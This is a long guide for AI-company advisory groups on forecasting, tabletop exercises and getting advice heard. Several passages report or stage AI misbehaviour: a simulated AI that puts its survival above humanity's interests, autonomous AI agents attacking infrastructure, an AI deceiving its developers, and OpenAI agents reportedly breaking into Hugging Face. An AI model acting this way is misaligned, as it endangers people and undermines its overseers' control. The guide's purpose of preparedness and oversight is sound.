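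Unlike with the other methods, a host that uses the mean is guaranteed never to do worse than it would on average by picking one member at random. The seven members' own scores average 0.579 if the attack happens and 0.136 if it doesn't. The mean forecast beats that average by 0.058 in both cases. This gap is exactly the variance of the seven forecasts, which can't be negative.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. A member who believes the chance is 30% and reports 30% can expect a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% to sound reassuring worsens the expected score to 0.25.

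*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives average scores, as of October 2025, of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts) and 0.101 for the language model GPT-4.5. A group can compare its own score with these only if it answers the same questions, because easier questions produce lower scores.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same experts about AI roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

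Each survey has five or six questions, with background figures and rules for deciding the answer. For a quantity such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, experts give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. They also explain their reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Experts get $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and for good explanations. Unlike in a Delphi exercise, experts do not revise their answers in a second round.

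The institute also compared the people who answered with those invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about risks from AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered. Employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. When Murphy and colleagues gave the underrepresented groups more weight, the main results hardly changed.

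In spring 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers in June. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

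The median expert saw an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters gave 2047. It is easy to read "2050" as an even chance of AGI by 2050, but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century:

0.80 × 0.50 = 40% by 2050

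0.80 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065

These figures are rough because each is the product of two medians that may come from different people. They imply that the probability reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

The panel also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this figure, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and gave an even chance of it reaching eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, and the public expected it by 2037.

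The experts' two answers together imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected the rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours to take about eight months and the rise from 3.4 to eight hours to take more than three years, though each is about 1.2 doublings. Some experts may have good reasons to expect this, but a facilitator who saw it in a small group should ask about it.

### How the forecasts have held up

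On 8 May, while that survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, with a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result already accounted for 84% of the rise the median expert expected by the end of the year.

The panel did worse on an earlier forecast, made in late 2025, of the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A note under the post adds that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Other models had collectively solved three of them already. The forecast was still too low, but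 two or three problems accounted for much of the error.

The institute had also found earlier that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three older tests. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is another example. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder fourth tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

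These results are all test scores, so they don't show that experts also underestimate how fast companies will adopt AI or how many jobs it will replace. A group that shifted every forecast toward faster progress could easily overcorrect. Replacing experts with superforecasters doesn't seem to help much either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

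### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results, which the table compares with those of 2023.

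| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the sample | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| Chance of human extinction or similarly severe loss of power, median | 5% | 10% |
| The same, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer in little more than a year. The change between 2022 and 2023 was larger, from about 2060 to 2047. However, AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the group also expanded its invitations from authors at two publication venues to authors at six, so some of that change could come from asking different people.

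The median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe loss of power doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump this far when a few of them change their minds. Across the three versions of the question that Portfolio combines, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the new median only just reached that figure.

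The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each set and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

An older survey is a reason not to read too much into the trend. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that experts saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, under a different definition. The date in AI Impacts' first survey, in 2016, was 2061. The newest date, 2042, is back within the older range.

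### What a group of eight can learn from this

Eight people are a very small sample. Suppose half of all qualified experts would put a risk above 20% and half below. If a host picked eight at random, at least six would be on the same side 29% of the time, and the host might mistake this for broad agreement. One person's absence can also change the mean considerably. In the hospital example, it falls from 28% to 19% without the member who estimated 80%.

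Hosts don't choose forecasters at random, which can skew the results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a question about extinction or severe loss of power was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI researchers had given 5% in 2023. The wording and dates differed a little, but the gap is so large that most of it probably comes from who chose to attend. Expert surveys may skew the other way by including too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

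Members who read the same papers and trust the same people also tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove a shared mistake. If the errors of *n* members have an average correlation of *r*, the group is worth this many independent forecasters:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Eight members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasters (8 ÷ 4.5), and even a hundred such members are equivalent to only about two. With a correlation of 0.2, eight members are equivalent to 3.3. A host therefore gains much more by recruiting people who think differently than by adding people who agree. The host could also ask an AI system for a forecast. In a Metaculus forecasting tournament in spring 2026, one bot ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 who answered most of the questions.

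The wording of a question can affect a forecast as much as the choice of experts. AI Impacts' respondents expected the automation of every occupation 56 years later than machines that can do every task, although the two sound almost the same, and the researchers aren't sure why. In a small poll in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI at the level of a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. The LEAP panel's date is much later partly because the panel was asked a harder question.

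LEAP has also had trouble with wording. One question asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as if they were the chances of each outcome. But someone who is sure that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed this out, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

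Even a precise question can exclude events that matter to the host. In May and June 2026 the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. That distinction would have mattered little to a company with foreign customers.

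Forecasts go out of date quickly too. The LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 lasted a few months at most, and AI Impacts' answers were almost two years old when they appeared. A group should put an expiry date on each forecast, perhaps three months for a model's capabilities and a year for something slower, such as employment. It should also forecast again whenever a new model passes a figure members had expected to take years to reach. Members can do this by email in half an hour.

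### Reporting the spread

Suppose the host has said that it will restrict its model if the chance of a hospital attack is above 25%. In the invented example, the mean is above that threshold, at 27.9%, but the median and the geometric mean of the odds are not. Whether the host restricts the model would then depend on how the forecasts were combined, which the directors may never hear about. They need to know that three of the seven members gave forecasts above the threshold and four gave forecasts below it.

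Seven members can have a median forecast of 20% whether they all answer 20% or their answers range from 5% to 80%. If they all agree, they may know the subject well, or they may all have read the same report. A wide range suggests that somebody has information or assumptions that the others lack, and the host may want to find out what that is before it decides.

Wide disagreement is normal in this field. Murphy and colleagues found that 51% of the spread in LEAP's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from each expert's own uncertainty. A quarter of the experts saw less than a 30% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter saw more than an 81% chance. The median of 60% describes neither group. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* handles a similar split well by giving both groups'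 figures instead of merging them. AI forecasting experts saw a 20% chance of six years' progress happening in two, while superforecasters saw 8%.

Summaries can lose this detail even when the full results contain it. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complains that a LEAP blog post made superforecasters sound more optimistic about AI's forecasting ability than the full report did. Good Judgment has an interest here because its business depends on human superforecasters, but the difference still matters because a busy director is likely to read only the summary.

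There are good objections to reporting the spread. A director who dislikes the advice can say that the experts disagree and do nothing. In a small group, people may also guess who gave the extreme answer, which could make members more timid next time. The group can reduce the first problem by giving one combined figure as well, using a rule it chose in advance. It can reduce the second by leaving out names and letting the facilitator write up the reasons. For the hospital example, the report to the directors might read:

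*Seven members forecast the chance of an attack within three years. Their answers were 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 80%, with a median of 20%. The member at 80% believes that criminals can already get past the model's safeguards. The member at 5% believes that they have easier ways to attack hospitals. A test of the safeguards, which would take about two weeks, could show whether the first belief is right. These forecasts expire in three months.*

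## Rehearsing decisions with scenarios and exercises

An advisory group can help a company's directors rehearse an emergency, such as criminals using the company's model to shut down a hospital network. Rehearsing can help the directors find out who is allowed to switch the model off in the middle of the night and whether anyone has that person's phone number. They would not learn this from a forecast that put the chance of such an attack at, say, 20%.

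A scenario describes a course of events, not necessarily the most likely one, that people use to test their plans. In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers and respond to a scenario as it unfolds. A facilitator tells them about new events and decides the results of their actions.

### What a rehearsal can and cannot show

Exercises are good for finding problems that are hard to see on paper, since each department's plan can look sensible until people try to carry out all the plans at once. Two managers may each believe that the other can order a shutdown. The security team may need three hours to reach the one director who knows whom to call in government. The lawyers may plan to say nothing while the press office plans to announce everything.

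An exercise can't show how likely its events are, because the organisers chose them. If war breaks out in seven of ten runs, that doesn't mean there is a 70% chance of war. Rich Girven, who writes about RAND's exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Detail makes this easy to forget. Suppose a scenario has five steps: criminals get past the model's safeguards, the model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the criminals break in, the backups fail, and the company takes a day to notice. If each step is 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five happen is:

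0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 33%

One step in a scenario often makes the next more likely. If the first step is 80% likely and each of four later steps is 95% likely given the earlier ones, the whole scenario has about a 65% chance of happening. But a scenario can never be more likely than its least likely step, and adding steps can't raise its probability.

Added details make a story more convincing. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group about the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group's estimate was about three times as high, although both events together cannot be more likely than the break alone.

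An unlikely scenario can be worth rehearsing, just as an office can hold a fire drill without expecting a fire that week. Organisers should avoid presenting the scenario as a forecast, and players should prefer responses that would also work if the details were different.

### The Intelligence Rising game

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) analyses 43 games, totalling almost 200 hours of play, that three of the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The most powerful technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

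The players form four teams. Two of them play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play technology companies, such as Microsoft or Alphabet on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Each turn covers two years:

1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, which can be almost anything from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research capacity among projects on a chart of future technologies. It can keep either choice secret.
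3. All the teams commit themselves before they learn what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator works out all the results together, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

The American team faces an election every second turn, and the result depends partly on a dice roll. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, another roll helps decide whether the system is safe.

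Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. The groups included seven think tanks or charities, seven university courses, six student groups, four AI companies and two insurers. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance, or were training to.

The facilitators sorted their observations into twelve recurring patterns. Companies usually sided with their own governments, although the American companies deceived theirs more often. Spying and hacking were common, and teams frequently stole each other's AI models or research secrets. Companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered but often put little of their own research effort into it. Governments tended to focus on earlier problems, so some were still working on misinformation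 when companies were close to radically transformative AI. Global stability started at 7 out of 10 and often fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

In quite a few games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Games tended to end better when states coordinated, or when teams paused before reaching the most advanced systems.

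Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. The designers arranged for companies to race ahead unless governments acted early, so it's not surprising that governments fell behind. The refusal to delay is more interesting, because the rules allowed a delay and many of the players already worried about AI risk. Even so, players may have refused because they wanted to see how the race ended after four hours of play, and because an unlucky dice roll wouldn't hurt anyone.

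Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the study. They filled in a record form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the rest depended on memory. They also regularly swapped lessons, so their accounts aren't independent. The players were mostly young, well educated, affluent and from Europe or North America. The game left out start-ups, although small companies were building some of the best AI products.

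The choice of players matters especially for the finding that the Chinese government team tended to take safety at least as seriously as the American one. Most of the people playing China were Western, so the games show how these players imagined the Chinese government would behave. The study's account of how players changed their minds is only the impression of the facilitators, who were preparing a separate study with surveys and interviews.

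### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND's exercises are shorter and start with an emergency. By late 2025 its team had run 52 of them, using nine scenarios, according to Girven. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number in the hundreds.

A typical exercise takes two hours and has two turns. Ten to sixteen players, who don't need to prepare, act as senior American officials who have to advise the president. Note-takers record what the players disagree about, what information they ask for, and which powers or plans they wish they had. Some runs end with backcasting, in which the players work backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done earlier to prevent it.

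*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits cars, drones, robots and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and taking over factories.

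If China was behind the attack, the players wanted to mobilise quickly to head off a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait, but if AI agents were behind it, they wanted China's help to lock down computer networks. The United States could hardly do both at once, so the players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

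They also found no good way to shut down some machines without shutting down all of them. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on an official list of critical sectors. Many of these systems belong to private companies, some of them abroad, so the government would need the companies' cooperation at very short notice.

The organisers had hidden the attacker's identity, so players were bound to find that identifying attackers was important. The clash between the players' responses is a more useful result, because a government can prepare for it. For example, it could work out in advance which military steps would make it impossible to ask China for help a day later.

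In 2026 RAND took the same method to Europe with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable model with few safeguards became available for anyone to download, so any influence the ministers had over the first developer was now of little use.

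The officials had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident became a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about what they were facing. They had no independent way to assess the model and relied on whatever its developer chose to share. International negotiations were too slow to help.

The American and European players agreed that governments need their own ability to analyse AI models. Their agreement makes the point more persuasive, but less so than if two unconnected organisations had reached it by different methods. Another RAND scenario led to a similar conclusion. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) starts with China announcing a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company claims to have built it already. According to Girven, a recurring theme of the scenario's six runs was the need for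 a credible way to check such a claim.

*AI National Security Scenarios* is based on a full-day scenario exercise that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, organised with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The paper calls its findings preliminary but recommends immediate government action because it judges that the most challenging scenarios are becoming more plausible. That judgement needs support from outside the exercise, such as forecasts or tests of real models.

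### Playing out the arrival of superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs a four-hour exercise for 8 to 14 people. In the opening scenario, an American company has built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen a copy. According to its *About Us* page, the group has run the exercise more than 30 times, with players including congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

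Most runs end with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Cyberattacks happen in every run, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few runs end in a world war. As with Intelligence Rising, the starting point explains some of this. Each run starts in April 2027 with a race already under way, because the organisers think their scenario is close to a solid prediction only up to then.

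Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI in one run of a crisis simulation. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, and the AI became more capable as the game went on. Adler writes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* that he rolled dice to determine what his character valued, which produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's interests. He also notes that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have better plans. Players who defeat a human in this role therefore learn little about whether they could defeat a real superintelligence.

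### Checking a written scenario: AI 2027

A group can also write down a scenario with dates and figures and later check it against events. The AI Futures Project did this with *AI 2027*, which it published in April 2025 after more than a dozen tabletop exercises. The scenario describes AI progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, when AI that has been improving itself becomes superhuman. It has two endings, one of them disastrous for humanity.

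In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. For each measurable prediction, they compared how fast the measure had moved with how fast it moved in the scenario, then combined the results into a single overall pace. They considered the qualitative predictions separately. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts real progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

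If that pace continued, the scenario's three years would take about four years and seven months:

36 months ÷ 0.65 = 55 months

The scenario would then end around August 2029 instead of December 2027. This date is only a rough guide because the scenario assumes that AI will speed up AI research, so a small early delay could grow, or a later acceleration could make up for it.

The single figure also doesn't show some large differences. For example, AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and their valuations were behind it, but the grade for money averaged the two.

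One reader objected that the grading probably underestimated uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up the work of AI researchers, though the reader admitted that the uncertainty was very wide. The AI Futures Project agreed that it needed better estimates. When the project wrote *AI 2027*, METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The project has since lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. It now thinks that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally believed it was at the start. Uplift therefore rose significantly during the year, but the rise looks small when measured against the original estimate, which was too high. The project argues that this may have made the grade too harsh.

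They are probably right about uplift. But they chose the starting figure, so a reader who relied on the original scenario was still misled about how much AI was already helping. A group that grades its own scenario should report scores against both the original and the corrected figures and explain the difference.

The first year was also the least dramatic part of the scenario, so a good or bad grade for 2025 is weak evidence of whether an AI would deceive its developers in 2027 or how governments would respond. *AI 2027* still deserves credit for including enough figures to be graded. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast that year's test scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion, and those forecasts can be checked too.

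Writing out a scenario also takes little effort and can test a policy before anyone organises an exercise. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals turn out to have serious flaws when somebody tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. A proposal to halt dangerous training runs, for example, needs a scene in which somebody notices the run and another in which the company obeys. An advisory group can ask for both scenes before it endorses the proposal.

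### A fire drill for an intelligence explosion

The Anthropic Institute's research agenda includes a "fire drill", and Anthropic asks what kind of tabletop exercise would really test the decisions of a lab's leaders, its board and governments. Anthropic also asks what the AI equivalent of the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow could be, and suggests that it might connect two companies, or a company and a state.

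Axios' *Behind the Curtain* took the question as a sign that Anthropic does not think the problem is decades away. Jack Clark, who leads the Institute, had just estimated a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. Axios also described the agenda as a way for Anthropic to strengthen its image as the responsible lab.

The May 2026 agenda poses the drill as an open question, without giving a date or claiming that Anthropic has held one. The AI Futures Project's exercise already covers similar events, and researchers from several labs have played it. But a researcher who plays a chief executive can't show how the real one would behave. To test what Anthropic wants to test, the drill would need the real leaders, directors and officials to take part.

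The drill should also start from the company's own data. In a tabletop exercise, the facilitator announces that AI research has doubled in speed, but in a real company somebody would have to notice the change in the figures, believe it and tell the board. An unannounced drill could give research managers realistic internal measurements, clearly labelled as an exercise, and measure how long the news takes to reach a director.

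### A half-day exercise for ten people

The hospital attack from the forecasting example makes a suitable first exercise for an AI company and its advisory group. It is easy to understand, and the company can do something about it. Two of the ten people run the exercise, one as facilitator and the other as note-taker. The other eight play:

- the chief executive
- the head of safety
- the head of security
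- the general counsel
- the manager responsible for business customers
- a director from the board's safety committee
- the chair of the advisory group
- the outside world, including the government, the hospitals and the press

People should play their own jobs wherever possible. At the start, the facilitator hands out one page of facts:

- It is 9 a.m. on a Tuesday next March. The company released its newest model six weeks ago.
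- Before the release, testers got past the safeguards against hacking in 2 out of 100 attempts. The company decided that this was acceptable.
- Forty hospitals use the model to manage beds and staff rotas.
- The chief executive is on a plane and nobody can reach her until the afternoon. Her player may listen during the first event but not speak.
- The company's real policies, contracts and phone lists apply.

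After a 15-minute briefing, there are three events of 50 minutes each, with a 15-minute break before the last one.

| Start | Time in the story | News | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | A hospital network has lost its patient records. A security researcher believes that the attackers used the company's model, but the logs are unclear. | Who is in charge? Who tells the government and the advisory group, and when? |
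| 10:05 | Tuesday, 6 p.m. | The logs link 30 accounts to the attack. The government asks the company to suspend the model, which would also cut off the 40 hospitals that use it. | Suspend it for everyone, for some customers or for nobody? Who can give the order, and how long would it take? |
| 11:10 | Thursday, 8 a.m. | The attackers have switched to another developer's model, which anyone can download. A newspaper has the results of the tests from before the release. | Lift the restrictions or keep them? What should the company publish? Who warns the other developer? |

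The switch to a downloadable model is adapted from RAND's European exercises. The facilitator should also prepare two versions of Thursday's news. If the players suspended the model for everyone, a hospital reports having to turn patients away. If they left it running, a second network goes down.

Players begin each event by spending five minutes privately writing down what they would do, as in a Delphi round. Then they discuss it and decide. When somebody says "I'd call the ministry", the facilitator asks for the name and phone number of the person they would call.

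For every decision, the note-taker records what the players chose, who made the choice, which document gave that person the power, how long it took, what information was missing and who disagreed. An entry might read:

*Event 2. After 34 minutes, the head of safety suspended the 30 accounts and all new customers, but not the hospitals. She could not name a document that let her do this. The general counsel thought that only the chief executive could. Nobody knew whether the engineers could keep the hospitals connected.*

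The review takes up the last hour, from noon. The note-taker first reads out the decisions and how long each one took, without commenting on who did well. The players then ask what should have been in place a month earlier. They finish by choosing no more than five fixes, each with a person responsible and a deadline. For the entry above, the directors could give a named duty officer the power to suspend the model for 24 hours, and the engineers could test whether they can exempt the hospitals.

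### Common faults

Organisers sometimes decide the ending of an exercise in advance. Signs of this include two groups making opposite choices and getting the same result, or a facilitator who keeps finding reasons why a clever move failed. Fixing some events in advance can be useful. RAND, for example, gives every group much the same second turn, which makes their responses easier to compare. But it is misleading for organisers to report an ending they wrote as something the players discovered.

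Less obviously, the rules of an exercise can also predetermine its result. If they make hacking easy and treaties hard to enforce, players will hack often and few treaties will last. Before believing a result, the host should ask the organisers whether the rules would have allowed the opposite one.

Some players reveal that they lack real authority by repeatedly saying they would have to ask somebody else, which tells the host whom to invite next time. Others reveal it by agreeing within minutes to a step their boss would never accept. In one of the four Robot Insurgency runs, eleven of the twelve players were analysts and the other was a current or former government staff member. A group like that can spot missing plans, but it can't show whether a real cabinet would fund them.

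Exercises also benefit from a player who disagrees with the others. If all the players already worry about AI risk, the one playing the chief executive may be far more cautious than the real one, or may play the role as a cartoon villain. The host could give that role to someone from the sales department.

The most serious fault is a lack of follow-up. Its signs are a report full of advice for "stakeholders", with no names or deadlines, and a second exercise a year later in which the players discover the same gap. The host can easily check for this by having the facilitator ring the duty officer one evening, three months after the exercise, explain that it is a drill, and ask how to suspend the model and who has the authority to order it.

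## Getting advice heard before the decision

An exercise may convince an advisory group that somebody at the company needs the power to switch off a model at night, but the directors still have to hear this in time and decide what to do. The company may tell the group too little or consult it too late. A manager may tone down the group's objections in a summary, or nobody may reply to them.

### What members see and what they may repeat

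In the half-day exercise, testers beat the model's safeguards in 2 out of 100 attempts. Because the company had decided that 2% was acceptable, a manager could tell the advisory group that the model had passed its safety tests. Members would need to read the test report to learn about the 2% and point out that a criminal with the same success rate would succeed about 20 times in a thousand attempts.

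A group should therefore be able to read the documents behind a summary and talk to the people who wrote them, preferably without their managers present. Members also need enough time to do this. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later let three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

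A council that meets four days a year can't do this kind of work. It would do better to ask for the few documents that matter most to a decision and have paid staff or a hired specialist check them.

In return for access, hosts usually ask members to sign a confidentiality agreement. Some secrets deserve protection, such as customers' data or details that would help an attacker, but agreements differ in how much else they cover. Axon's agreement barred board members from discussing products that never reached the market. A broader agreement could also cover the members' advice. The company could then announce that it had consulted its experts about a product, and members who had opposed the product could not say so. The public would probably assume they had approved, so such a clause makes ethics washing easy.

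A prospective member should ask for at least one exception to secrecy, allowing members to say whether they supported the decision if the host mentions the group in public. The agreement should also end each kind of secrecy once it is no longer needed, so a launch plan, for example, would stop being secret on launch day.

### When the host asks

A company can ask for advice while it is still choosing between options, after it has chosen, or after it has told the public. Changing course gets harder at each stage. Once the chief executive has announced a product, dropping it means backing down in public, and engineers may already have worked on it for months.

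Outside testers often see an AI model only when it is nearly finished. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Testers can still find a dangerous capability in time for the company to add a safeguard, but by then the company has paid to build the model and wants to sell it.

OpenAI consulted mathematicians at a similarly late point. According to its *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. By 21 September, the company said, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, which surprised OpenAI's own mathematicians. OpenAI announced that day that it was working with an independent group on how to review such results and tell the field about them. OpenAI already had the results, but the group could still influence what mathematicians heard and when.

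### Recording dissent

A manager might tell the directors that the advisory group "raised some concerns", which could mean anything from one member's mild doubt to a unanimous warning. The group should therefore send the vote count and the dissenters' own reasons straight to the directors.

METR has shown how a reviewer can make disagreement visible to outsiders too. METR, which is not an advisory group, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated research and development. Anthropic planned changes to the report after seeing the review. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its original review with an updated one that accounted for the planned changes, and explained how the two differed.

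After these changes, the reviewers still wrote in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, they thought that a survey about the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. Readers can see both METR's original objections and those that remained after the changes.

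The timing was a bigger problem, because the review covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models and so did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had developed by then. A careful review of the previous model can improve the next report, but it comes too late to affect that model's release. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November.

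### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI launched its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025 to advise it on healthy use of ChatGPT and its video app, Sora. The members include researchers who study children's use of media, digital treatments for depression, and the effects of technology on emotions (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). OpenAI had already consulted many of them informally. While it was designing parental controls, for instance, they helped it decide which controls to build first and how to word the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress.

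OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. In the announcement, it did not promise to consult the council before launching a product, to answer the council's advice in writing, or to let the council publish.

Critics soon noticed a gap in the members' expertise. One press report was headlined *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The gap mattered because the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him more than 200 times. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths.

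A few hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. He had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. The council had met only once, the week before, mainly to get to know the teams it would advise, so it almost certainly had not given a considered opinion on the plan.

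| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 October 2025 | OpenAI introduces the council, and Altman announces erotic chat, planned for December |
| December 2025 | The planned launch month passes, and the new target is the first quarter of 2026 |
| January 2026 | The council unanimously warns against the feature |
| Early March 2026 | OpenAI postpones the launch again |
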